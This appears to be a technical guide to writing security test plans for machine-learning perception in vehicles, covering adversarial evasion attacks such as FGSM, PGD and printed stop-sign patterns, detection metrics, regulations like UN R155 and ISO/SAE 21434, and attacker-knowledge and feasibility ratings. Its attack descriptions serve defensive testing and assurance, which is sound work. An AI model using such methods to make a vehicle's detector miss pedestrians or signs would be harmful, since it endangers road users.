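# Security test plans for machine-learning perception in vehicles: attacker knowledge, attack budgets and pass/fail criteria

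## What is tested and how detection is measured

The perception component of a vehicle turns sensor data into a list of detected objects such as pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs. It consists of a trained model and the software that prepares the model's input and sorts its output. A security test measures how many of those objects the model still detects after someone deliberately alters the scene or the sensor data. Ordinary validation covers errors that occur without an attacker, such as those at dusk or in heavy rain. Because a security test adds an attacker who searches for errors and causes them, its result means little unless the test plan states what the attacker may change and how the testers count a miss.

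### From camera frame to brake

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes the traditional driving system as a cascade of perception, tracking, prediction and planning, and contrasts it with end-to-end systems that learn to drive directly from sensor data. The cascade is easier to test because an engineer can inspect what each stage passes to the next.

The software scales each camera frame to the size the detector accepts, for example 640 by 640 pixels. The detector, often a YOLO network that locates and classifies objects in a single pass, then proposes many candidate boxes. In the procedure that Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, each candidate has coordinates, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain anything) and a score for each class. Its confidence for a class is the objectness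 score multiplied by that class's score. The software discards every candidate below a confidence threshold. Several boxes usually survive for the same pedestrian, so non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and deletes those that overlap it by more than a set limit. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, a paper on a defence for such detectors, follow common practice and set the confidence threshold at 0.3 and the overlap limit at 0.4.

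The surviving boxes go to a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame. It opens a track only after H consecutive detections and deletes it only after R consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists (H, R) values of (4, 6) for Baidu's Apollo driving software, (3, 5) for the open-source Autoware.AI and (4, 40) for a tracker from the research literature. At 20 frames a second, an attacker would have to suppress detection of an object continuously for 0.3 seconds to delete its track in Apollo, and for two seconds to delete it in the research tracker. The planner computes a trajectory from the tracks, and the controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

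A car can still stop for a sign that its detector sometimes misses. Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with attack patterns from earlier papers, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and fed the measured detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, planner and controller. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten runs per setting, although the most effective pattern had an attack success rate of 71% against the detector alone. The tracker always picked up the sign before the car came within braking distance.

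Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, stress the opposite danger: perception output feeds planning and control with little human oversight, so an error can propagate and grow. The second half of the stop-sign experiment supports this. Wang and colleagues redesigned the patterns for the distances at which detection decides whether the car stops. Against one detector, YOLOv5, the attack's average success rate rose from 41% to 62%, while violations at 35 mph rose from none to all ten runs. The component figure alone would have predicted neither the harmless outcome nor the jump. A component test can still deliver that figure, and the plan has to specify which distances it covers.

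An attacker can enter this chain at several places. In *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving systems, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that 63% of the attacks changed the texture, shape or position of objects in the scene. Attacks on the sensor made up 28%, for instance by aiming laser light at a camera, injecting false points into a lidar scan, or putting a translucent film on the lens. Only 11% used the digital data path, with malicious software inside the vehicle changing data on its way to or between the components. A laboratory test that edits pixel values directly most closely resembles this last route, even when the engineer means it as a stand-in for a sticker on a sign. Wu and colleagues instead assume an attacker who cannot alter the image stream and must use patterns that the camera can photograph.

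### Evasion attacks and the attack budget

All of these are routes to an evasion attack, which changes a trained model's input at run time and causes the model to err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, which corrupts the data or the model during training, and from model extraction, which attackers use to obtain information about the model rather than to cause a wrong output. An evasion attack on a detector can make it miss an object, assign the object the wrong class, or shift the object's box so far that the position is useless.

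A gradient attack follows the slope of the model's loss, the error score that training pushes down, and changes each pixel in the direction that pushes it up. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, write it as

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

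where x is the clean image, y the correct answer, θ the model's weights and J the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of the slope, so every pixel value moves by the same amount ε, up or down. Computing the slope exactly requires the weights, which not every attacker has; PGD, the standard stronger attack, repeats the step many times.

The quantity ε is the attack budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Without one the test is trivial, because an attacker who may paint the whole image black will always win. A budget needs a way to measure the size of a change, and for images two norms are usual. If δ is the list of all changes to all pixel values, then

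L∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list of all the changes, so it combines changes across the image.

Papers often quote an L∞ budget of 8/255. An ordinary camera image stores red, green and blue values for each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most software rescales them to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all three values in every pixel at once, each by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The same budget is written "ε = 8" on raw values and "ε = 0.031" on rescaled ones, so if a plan gives the number without the scale, the tester has to guess which scale is meant.

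The choice of norm also determines which attacks fit the budget. A 640 by 640 image has about 1.23 million values, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces an L2 norm of roughly 35. An attacker limited only by an L2 budget of 35 could instead turn a square of about 20 by 20 pixels from black to white. An L∞ budget of 8/255 rules out that square, but both budgets allow the faint change to the whole image. Neither norm suits a printed patch very well, because the attacker can choose any colour inside it. The natural way to limit a patch is by its area.

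### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score a detector, testers need the ground truth, which is the true position of every object, marked by people in each image. They compare each predicted box with the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, a predicted box of the same size but 10 pixels too far right shares 3,000 square pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 5,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far right, the IoU is 0.33.

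With the usual matching threshold of 0.5, the first box is a true positive. The second counts twice against the detector: the box is a false positive, a report of something that is not there, and the pedestrian is a false negative, a miss. Two ratios follow:

recall = true positives / (true positives + misses)

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall is the share of real objects that the model detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Both depend on the confidence threshold. Wu and colleagues show an attacked stop sign that the model detects again when the threshold is lowered, along with a false detection elsewhere in the frame. A supplier could therefore raise recall by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. To prevent this, testers can fix the operating point before the test and report precision next to recall.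 The operating point consists of the confidence threshold and two overlap thresholds, one for removing duplicate detections and one for matching predictions to the ground truth.

Most papers on detection summarize performance in one number, the mean average precision (mAP). Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and generally reduces precision. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025) gives the two common variants: mAP@0.50 uses a single IoU threshold of 0.50, and mAP@0.50:0.95 averages over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

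### Why mAP is a poor basis for a safety verdict

A vehicle runs at one confidence threshold, while mAP averages over all of them, so mAP can rank attacks differently from the number of missed signs. When Chen and colleagues tested a YOLOv8 detector on stop signs, the FGSM attack gave an mAP of 72.7%, precision of 89.7% and recall of 61.0%, meaning that the detector missed nearly four signs in ten. Random Gaussian noise gave a lower mAP, 70.5%, but the detector missed fewer signs, with a recall of 63.1%.

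The average also treats all objects alike. If 20 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test set stand in the car's path and an attack hides only those 20, recall falls by two percentage points and mAP may barely change. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) analyzes a real street scene from the KITTI dataset in which the detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarm. Precision is 100% and recall is 56%, but neither figure reflects that one of the missed objects is a cyclist in danger of a fatal collision. The paper's proposed metric gives the scene a score of zero.

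*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) takes a milder approach and weights each object in the recall formula by how critical it is. The pass/fail result then depends on the weights, so someone has to justify them. Reporting recall separately by class and distance gives much of the same information with fewer choices to dispute.

mAP can also overstate an attack's success. Cao and colleagues show that patches can break one pedestrian's box into several fragments or shrink it to the head and shoulders. None of these boxes reaches an IoU of 0.5, so mAP drops sharply, but the detector still reports a person there and the car would presumably brake. They propose counting an attack as successful only if no predicted box touches the pedestrian at all. On one set of photographs, changing the patch design cut average mAP from 56% to 34%, which looks like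 a much stronger attack, but the share of images with a wholly hidden person fell from 28% to 22%.

Their rule is lenient. A box that barely touches a pedestrian's elbow counts as a detection, and they rely on argument rather than measurement to address whether a planner would stop for it. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) is close to the other extreme, defining a pedestrian detection as safe only if the predicted box fully contains the labelled one. The usual overlap threshold of 0.5 lies between the two, but it is a convention that nobody has derived from vehicle behaviour. A plan can use it but should explain why a box with that much overlap is good enough for the vehicle's planner.

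### Recall under attack and attack success rate

The rest of a test plan uses two measures. Recall under attack is the share of real objects in attacked input that the model still detects at the fixed operating point. Attack success rate is the share of objects detected on clean input that the attack makes the model miss or misclassify.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 pedestrians, the model detects 950 on clean images and 760 of those 950 under attack. Recall under attack is 760 / 1,000, or 76%. The attack removed 190 of the 950 clean-image detections, so its success rate is 190 / 950, or 20%. The two rates do not add up to 100% because the 50 pedestrians the model never detected count only in the denominator for recall.

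A poor detector can still have a low attack success rate. If a model detects 600 of the 1,000 people in clean images and 570 under attack, the attack's success rate is only 5% (30 of 600), but the model misses 430 people. A safety requirement should therefore set its threshold on recall under attack. The success rate helps to separate the misses caused by the attack from those the model makes anyway.

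Published success rates do not share one denominator, and some do not even count objects.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Recall under attack | objects detected in attacked input | all real objects |
| Attack success rate | objects detected clean, then missed or misread | objects detected clean |
| Success rate in Wu and colleagues | frames in which the attack succeeds | all attacked frames |
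| Practical success rate in Cao and colleagues | images with at least one pedestrian whom no box touches | images in which the detector had found a person |

An attack's success rate can be much higher when counted per image than per pedestrian. If an attack independently hides each pedestrian with a probability of 5%, and every image shows ten pedestrians, about 40% of the images contain at least one hidden pedestrian.

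The stop-sign study shows how much an attack's reported success rate can depend on whether it includes signs the detector misses without an attack. The 71% that Wang and colleagues report for the most effective pattern is an average over nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres. In the five bands beyond 20 metres, the detector, YOLOv2, did not find the clean sign either, but the attack still scored practically 100%. Averaged over all nine bands, the detection rate was 34% for the clean sign and 29% for the attacked one, so the pattern reduced detections by about one-seventh.

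## What regulations and standards ask for, and the parts of a test plan

The UN regulation on vehicle cybersecurity requires manufacturers to test their protective measures but sets no minimum for recall under attack. The ISO standards that engineers use alongside it describe how to find and treat risks, and leave the target values to the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore have to set and justify a threshold in the test plan, and the assessor has to judge that justification as well as the measured result.

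### UN Regulation No. 155

UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) makes cybersecurity part of type approval, the procedure in which an authority certifies a vehicle model before sale. It took effect in January 2021. In Europe, new vehicle types have had to comply since July 2022. According to Audi (2025), newly registered vehicles of older types have had to comply since 1 July 2024.

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), divides approval into two stages. First, the authority certifies the manufacturer's system for managing cyber risks, for at most three years. Then, for each vehicle type, the manufacturer must identify the critical elements, carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and perform "appropriate and sufficient testing" of that protection. The authority, or a technical service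 acting for it, checks a sample of the measures on a real vehicle, concentrating on the high risks. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer's testing was insufficient.

The regulation does not define "sufficient" or mention machine learning. Each authority adopts its own minimum performance levels and uploads them to a database where other authorities can comment on them. An authority could therefore expect a certain recall that is not in the regulation, so a manufacturer would benefit from asking before it finalizes the test plan.

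Annex 5 lists the threats that every risk assessment must consider. Most concern servers, communication links, software updates and data inside the vehicle, but a few are loosely related to perception. Item 16.3 covers interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. Item 32.1 includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. Item 20.3 covers circumventing monitoring systems, and the annex suggests comparing data from different sources to protect against manipulated sensor data.

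Under R155, an assessor can insist that the risk assessment cover attacks on perception, but cannot point to a line in Annex 5 that names them. The manufacturer must consider "any other relevant risk" beyond the listed ones, and must find another mitigation where the listed one is not enough. The mitigation listed for item 32.1 is to prevent and detect unauthorized access, which does nothing against a sticker on a stop sign, since nobody needs access to the car to put one up. A manufacturer could argue that the sticker falls outside R155, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the sticker touches neither the car nor its software. The magnet example weakens that argument, because a magnet also leaves the software alone and only falsifies what a sensor measures. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security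 took a similar view of the regulations in a conference presentation, describing the important automotive ones as largely lacking AI-specific features (BSI, 2023).

### The ISO standards

ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, gives manufacturers a method for the risk assessment. *Automotive Cyber Security*, a position paper from the German carmakers' association VDA, describes the standard's requirements as relevant to R155. Manufacturers commonly follow the standard but are not legally required to, since R155 mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of the knowledge that approval authorities need.

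The standard centres on the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). For a sign reader, the asset to protect is the correct reading of signs. The analyst describes what happens if a sign is misread (the car drives through a junction without stopping), who or what could cause it (someone alters the sign), and by which path (a printed pattern within view of the camera). The analyst then rates the severity of the harm and the feasibility of the attack, which depends largely on what the attacker knows, and combines the two ratings into a risk value. Finally, the manufacturer decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. A security test matters most when the decision is to reduce the risk, because someone then has to show that the chosen measure works. The standard does not specify what level of recall is enough to show this.

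ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as a detector missing a stop sign in heavy rain. It leaves deliberate attacks, such as a sticker that makes the detector miss the sign, to security standards such as ISO/SAE 21434. Many companies have separate teams for safety and security, and each may assume that the other has tested the model. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends the safety standards to AI components. Under it, the manufacturer derives safety requirements for the model and builds an argument, supported by evidence, that the model meets them. The requirements depend on the vehicle and its function, so the manufacturer again sets the numbers.

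Suppliers sometimes write "in accordance with" one of these standards next to a threshold. The assessor should ask for the clause and its wording, because a standard that prescribes how to set a target does not support any particular target.

### The EU AI Act and the UN's guidance on AI

The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), these include robustness, data security, transparency, human oversight and a conformity assessment before the product reaches the market. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It is more explicit about evasion than R155 because it requires providers to address, where appropriate, inputs designed to make a model err. It gives no figure for recall or any other measure.

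Article 15 does not apply directly to most cars, because Article 2 of the Act exempts products under certain older approval laws, including the EU's type-approval rules for motor vehicles, from most of the high-risk duties. The European Commission has to take those duties into account when it adopts new rules under the vehicle laws. A plan can still use Article 15 as a reason to test for evasion, but a supplier that presents a passed test as proof that a type-approved car complies with Article 15 is claiming compliance with a duty that the Act does not place on that car.

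The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) in June 2024. The document recommends that manufacturers validate and assess AI systems before deployment, and that software updates not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. It carries little weight, as its drafting history shows. It began as a draft resolution, became a "guidance document" in January 2024 because the drafters thought it was not yet mature, and was finally issued as "considerations". The representatives of Canada and the European Commission had seen no need to endorse it. In June 2025 the forum's working party on automated vehicles was still reporting discussions about whether to set up a group on AI. For driverless vehicles, whoever writes the test plan also has to check UNECE's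 framework of June 2026 and record which of its clauses the test is meant to serve.

### The BSI, ZF and TÜViT audit

Before any of these texts dealt with trained models in detail, BSI, the supplier ZF and the test house TÜViT tried to write requirements for such models and to audit one against a few of them. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) describes 50 requirements derived from existing safety and security standards. They cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation. Some apply to the whole vehicle system and others only to the AI part. The team rated how strongly it recommends each requirement at each of the four automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A to D, where D is the highest risk, so an auditor can select the requirements that match the risk of the function.

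The evaluation of each requirement has three steps:

1. **Parameter selection.** The auditor fills in whatever the requirement leaves open, such as the measure and its limit, and gives reasons.
2. **Audit procedure.** The auditor describes either the measurements to perform or the documents to inspect.
3. **Verdict.** The auditor compares the findings with the parameters and gives a pass or a fail.

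The first step, making the requirements concrete, takes the most effort. Requirement 7, for example, reads, "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." Nobody can test this until someone defines performance and specifies which worst case applies and how much error is allowed. The team rated the effort of making this requirement concrete as "major".

To try the method out, they compared ten driving functions and chose a traffic sign assistant, which shows the driver the signs currently in force. Lane keeping and the detection of other road users were more relevant to safety, but the sign assistant needed fewer resources and was simpler to audit. The model was a ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, trained on a public dataset with 43 classes of German signs. It received only images cropped to the sign. A real vehicle would need a separate detector to find the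 sign first, and the audit did not include one.

For requirement 7, the team measured performance by accuracy, the share of signs classified correctly, and required more than 90%. They chose heavy rain as the worst case and simulated it with an open-source image library. The model failed, with an accuracy of about 79% on 2,580 images. They then repeated the test using PGD with a budget of 0.3 instead of rain, and the model failed again, with an accuracy of about 21%.

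The model passed the other two requirements that the team tried. One was that training and test data be independent, and the documents showed that the developers had split the data before training. The other was that the model's decisions be explained. The team produced heat maps for 60 images per class, saw that the model relied mainly on the centre of the picture, and gave a pass. The PGD run reduced accuracy to 21% without changing the data split or the heat maps, so these two passes are not evidence that the model can resist attacks.

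Alagarswamy and colleagues give the 90% limit only as an example. In a real audit, domain experts would have to justify it for the function, its operating conditions and its level of automation, and judge whether the simulated drops resemble real rain. PGD changes the digital image, but attacks on the physical scene pose a larger threat and are more important to test. The team had tried only a few of its 50 requirements, in simulation and on a classifier simpler than the systems on the road.

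An assessor would also need to know the norm and scale of the 0.3 budget, which the paper does not state. If it is an L∞ limit on pixel values from 0 to 1, as is usual for PGD, the attacker could shift every value by about 77 of 255 levels, almost ten times the common budget of 8. An ordinary network would probably lose most of its accuracy under that attack. If it is an L2 limit, an attacker who spread it evenly over a picture of 32 by 32 pixels would change each value by less than 1.5 levels, and a drop to 21% would mean the model is extremely fragile. The paper also gives no accuracy on clean images, so a reader cannot tell how many of the errors in the rain were caused by the rain. A test plan can easily avoid both gaps by including a field for each item.

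BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* calls the audit project a first step towards a Technical Guideline, and B2B Cyber Security reported on a follow-up project that was to develop concrete test criteria. In January 2025, BSI submitted its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025) to the UN working party on automated vehicles. The working party's agenda, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*, lists the document under an item for exchanging views on AI in vehicles. Because it was submitted for discussion, it does not bind manufacturers, and a test plan that borrows a procedure or limit from it still has to explain why that part suits the vehicle under test.

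### Starting from a claim

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, advise auditors to begin with a clearly defined claim and then choose a test. They define a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will keep up a stated behaviour under stated conditions, judged by stated criteria. The simplest way to write a test plan is the reverse, starting with the attacks that the available software offers, running them and reporting the numbers.

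Suppose a team has a toolkit that includes PGD and runs it with the default settings. The detector keeps a recall of 85%, and the team writes that it is "robust against adversarial attacks". The person who chose the defaults has now decided what the claim means, probably without having a car in mind. A claim that could guide a test would read:

*Build 4.2 of the pedestrian detector finds at least 80% of the pedestrians between 5 and 40 metres away, in daylight city traffic, when an attacker who knows the model completely changes each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels.*

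An engineer can derive the test from this sentence, and a reader can see that it covers neither stickers nor pedestrians at night. If the risk assessment is about stickers, the claim is the wrong one, and the team finds that out before spending weeks on the test.

The advice rests on a review of 74 studies and a survey of 128 researchers and practitioners in the summer of 2026. About 81% of those surveyed agreed that an audit should define its claim, its boundaries and its justified exclusions. This is evidence of professional opinion, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that audits improve when auditors follow the requirements. The consulting firm Deloitte helped fund the work but, according to the paper, had no role in its design or analysis. The rule makes sense even without the survey, because a measurement cannot support a claim that nobody wrote down, and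 a team that writes its claim after seeing the result can always choose one that the result supports.

They also advise standards bodies to require auditors to justify their choice of test, metric and threshold, rather than mandate the same ones for every system, because domains and risks differ. But two suppliers can then both report a pass after meeting very different thresholds, and a buyer who sees only the verdicts will not notice.

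### The fields of the plan

A plan needs eleven fields. The example continues the claim about the pedestrian detector, and its values are invented.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour to be shown and the attack it must withstand | The sentence above |
| Item and version | Everything that affects the output | Build 4.2: weights, image scaling, removal of duplicate boxes |
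| Operational design domain | Roads, speeds, weather and light that the claim covers | City streets up to 50 km/h, daylight, dry or light rain |
| Attacker | What the attacker knows and can reach | Knows the whole model; edits camera images |
| Budget | The largest change, with norm and scale | L∞, 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| Data | Source, number and labelling of the objects | 3,000 pedestrians from recordings never used in development |
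| Metric | The measure and its operating point | Recall under attack; confidence 0.3, duplicate overlap 0.4, matching IoU 0.5 |
| Threshold | The limit, with its derivation | At least 80% in each distance band |
| Procedure | Attack, settings, software versions and order of work | PGD with stated steps, step size and restarts |
| Verdict | The rule that turns results into pass or fail | Fail if any band is below the threshold |
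| Owner | Who runs the test, who signs and who acts on a fail | Named test engineer; named approver outside the development team |

The item field is easy to fill in too narrowly. A supplier may give only the network's name, but changing the image scaling or confidence threshold can alter recall even when the weights stay the same. GlobalPlatform's *AI Cybersecurity in Automotive* (2026), a presentation on certification, defines the scope of an evaluation to include the model and its weights, the logic before and after it, its interfaces, the software it depends on at run time, and its update and retraining mechanisms. A plan can follow that list and add a checksum for each file. The assessor can then verify that the tested files are the ones in the vehicle, and the team can tell after an update whether it has to test again.

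The test plan also needs an entry for components from other companies. If the detector builds on a network that another supplier trained, the team may not know which data that supplier used. Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement about such dependencies only after participants in their survey pointed out that it was missing. Under this requirement, the auditor must identify outside components, assess how their failure or change could affect the system, and state how limited access to them restricts the conclusion.

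For the data field, Alagarswamy and colleagues want the auditor to keep all images of one scene in the same set and take test images from different recordings than the training images. Successive frames of one recording are almost identical, so a model trained on one frame has in effect been trained on the next, even if the training and test sets contain different pictures.

The attacker field describes the attacker the car must withstand, whose knowledge of the model may differ from the tester's. A tester with access to the weights can simulate an attacker who lacks them, but a tester without the weights cannot compute the gradients that a fully informed attacker would use. If the supplier withholds the weights, the procedure field must record this, and the claim may have to be narrowed.

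The plan names an owner so that a failed test leads to a decision to retrain the model, restrict the function or accept the risk. The engineer who ran the test rarely has the authority to make that decision. If the owner is also responsible for the launch date, the plan should record this and name a second signatory.

The team should settle all eleven fields, date them and have them signed before the first attack runs. Later changes are acceptable, for instance if the labels turn out to be wrong, but each needs a date and a reason. The signed plan also helps with approval, because UNECE requires the application under R155 to describe the manufacturer's tests and their results. Any supporting material the manufacturer keeps for inspection must remain available for at least ten years after production ends.

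### Leaving adversarial tests out

An assurance method from 2024, by contrast, lets a team skip the tests if it argues that adversarial robustness is not relevant to its use case and experts approve the argument. There is a good case for allowing this, since strong attacks take computing time and skilled people, and one participant in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". On its page about automated vehicles, however, BSI asks that AI systems demonstrate "maximum resilience" against adversarial attacks.

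The argument is most convincing when an attacker cannot influence the input. That is hard to claim for a forward-facing camera on a public road, because anyone can put an object in front of it. Experts can also overlook a possible attacker when the camera faces inwards. Alagarswamy and colleagues rated attacks on driver monitoring as "unrealistic" when they chose a function for their audit, yet the driver sits directly in front of that camera and may have a reason to deceive it, for example to look at a phone without triggering a warning. They were looking for a convenient test case and did not mean to exempt anything, but a team could easily copy the rating into an exclusion.

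A team may instead concede that an attack is possible but argue that it would do no harm. If an attack causes a sign assistant that only displays speed limits to show the wrong number, the driver can still read the sign. This argument fails if another function uses the output. The audit team noted that the same assistant might fall under ASIL A if an automated driving system adjusted the car's speed to the signs it reads. An exclusion therefore has to name the functions that receive the output, and it no longer applies when a new one is added.

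A team may want to skip the component test because it expects the tracker or a second sensor to catch the error. It then has to support that claim with a larger adversarial test of the whole chain, in which the attacker knows about the tracker or sensor. In the stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues, the tracker made up for the detector's misses only until the attack patterns were redesigned.

The weakest reason for not testing is that nobody has yet attacked such a system on the road. R155 defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, so a threat stays in the risk assessment even if it has caused no incidents. The lack of incidents may lower the risk rating, and a low rating can justify a smaller test.

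In most cases a team can defend a partial exclusion more easily than a complete one. If the vehicle checks cryptographically that its camera images are authentic, the team can reasonably exclude an attacker who alters them on the way to the detector. The same evidence doesn't justify excluding stickers, because the camera would also sign an image of a stickered sign. The plan should record an exclusion in the same fields as a test: the claim, the version and roads it covers, the evidence, and the approver. The approver should be someone who neither built the model nor would pay for the excluded test.

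## Choosing what the attacker knows: white-box, grey-box and black-box tests

The test plan sets what the attacker knows, which determines the attacks testers can run. A tester without the model's weights has to use other models or the detector's responses to infer how each pixel affects the output, and usually does less damage with the same budget. Readers therefore need to know how much the attacker knew to interpret a result such as 80% recall under attack.

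### Three levels and six items

The NIST (2025) taxonomy has three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, training data and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between these two levels.

NIST's examples show how wide the grey-box category is. One attacker knows the model's architecture but not its weights, while another knows both but not the training data. PGD requires the weights but not the training data, so the second attacker can run the same gradient attacks as a white-box attacker, while the first cannot compute exact gradients of the target model. Two suppliers could each test against a different one of these attackers and both report passing a "grey-box test". For evasion tests,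 it is more practical to call an attacker white-box if they know the architecture, weights and defences, whether or not they have seen the training data.

The plan should therefore list what the attacker knows, item by item.

| Item | What the attacker gains from it | Who might plausibly have it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Can build a similar model to practise on | Anyone who reads the supplier's publications or licence notices |
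| Weights | Can compute exact gradients | Owner who extracts the model from a control unit |
| Training data | Can train a closer copy of the model | Labelling contractor whose files leak |
| Preprocessing | Can design changes that survive scaling and cropping | Engineer at a supplier that shares the interface specification |
| Defence | Can design the attack to get past it | Insider on the development team |
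| Output scores | Can tell whether a small change helped | Workshop technician with diagnostic access; a passer-by sees only whether the car brakes |

"Grey-box" covers every combination between complete knowledge and none, which makes 62 if each item is either known or unknown. The plan should also record how the testers will keep to the list, because a tester inside the company can easily copy the real scaling code from the project's repository while simulating an attacker who has never seen it.

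Theplan lists how the attacker delivers the change separately from what the attacker knows, although people sometimes treat "physical" as a fourth level of knowledge or as another word for black-box. Gao's Delft master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, classes physical attacks broadly as black-box because anyone can put stickers on a sign without knowing the model. That is true of random stickers, but RP2, one of the sticker attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, calculates its pattern from the model's loss.

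### Rating the feasibility of an attack

The risk assessment in ISO/SAE 21434 also covers the attacker's knowledge. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) lists three ways to rate how feasible an attack is: by attack potential, by the CVSS scoring system for software vulnerabilities, or by attack vector, which depends only on how close the attacker has to get. Attack potential is the useful one here because it scores knowledge explicitly. The analyst adds up scores for five factors, and a higher sum means the attack takes more effort and is therefore less feasible.

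*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reproduces the standard's example scores for time, expertise, knowledge and opportunity. The scores for equipment come from *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025).

| Factor | Example scores |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, 1 week 1, 1 month 4, 6 months 17, longer 19 |
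| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A sum of up to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

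Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Expertise is general skill, which *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) separates from knowledge of the particular system. A machine-learning researcher who has never worked with the carmaker is an expert with only public knowledge. The window of opportunity depends on access. An owner can spend as long as she likes with her car, while a thief has only a few minutes.

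These scores are examples in an informative part of the standard, and published versions differ. An attack that takes up to six months scores 17 for time in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, 10 in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), which takes its scale from ISO/IEC 18045, and 4 in the version that Röttgermann and colleagues print. The difference between 17 and 4 is enough to turn a low rating into a high one. The plan should include the scale from the edition of the standard in use.

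Neither NIST nor the standard maps the three testing levels to knowledge scores, but a rough mapping is possible. Black-box attacks need only public information. Grey-box attacks use restricted information, which organizations share with each other, such as the preprocessing settings a supplier gives to the carmaker. White-box attacks use weights and details of defences, which are confidential design data, or strictly confidential if only a few named people can open the files. An attacker who has to obtain them from the company scores 7 or 11 points for knowledge.

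*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) applies the scale to two attacks on a vehicle's control system. The first attacker needs no design data and fits a model to recorded traffic from the vehicle's network. The paper rates this as at most a week's work for a proficient person with public knowledge, a moderate window of opportunity and a laptop, for a total of 8 points, or high feasibility. The second attacker needs the confidential design parameters, expert skill and up to a month, which alone give 17 points. If the window and equipment are the same as for the first attacker, the total is 21, or low feasibility.

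The same arithmetic for a pedestrian detector might look like this, with invented ratings:

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by prints a published pattern | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 (high) |
| Outsider develops a pattern on similar models | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 (high) |
| Attacker obtains the weights from an insider | 4 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 22 (low) |
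| Owner extracts the weights, no known method | 17 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 (very low) |
| Owner extracts the weights, published method | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (high) |

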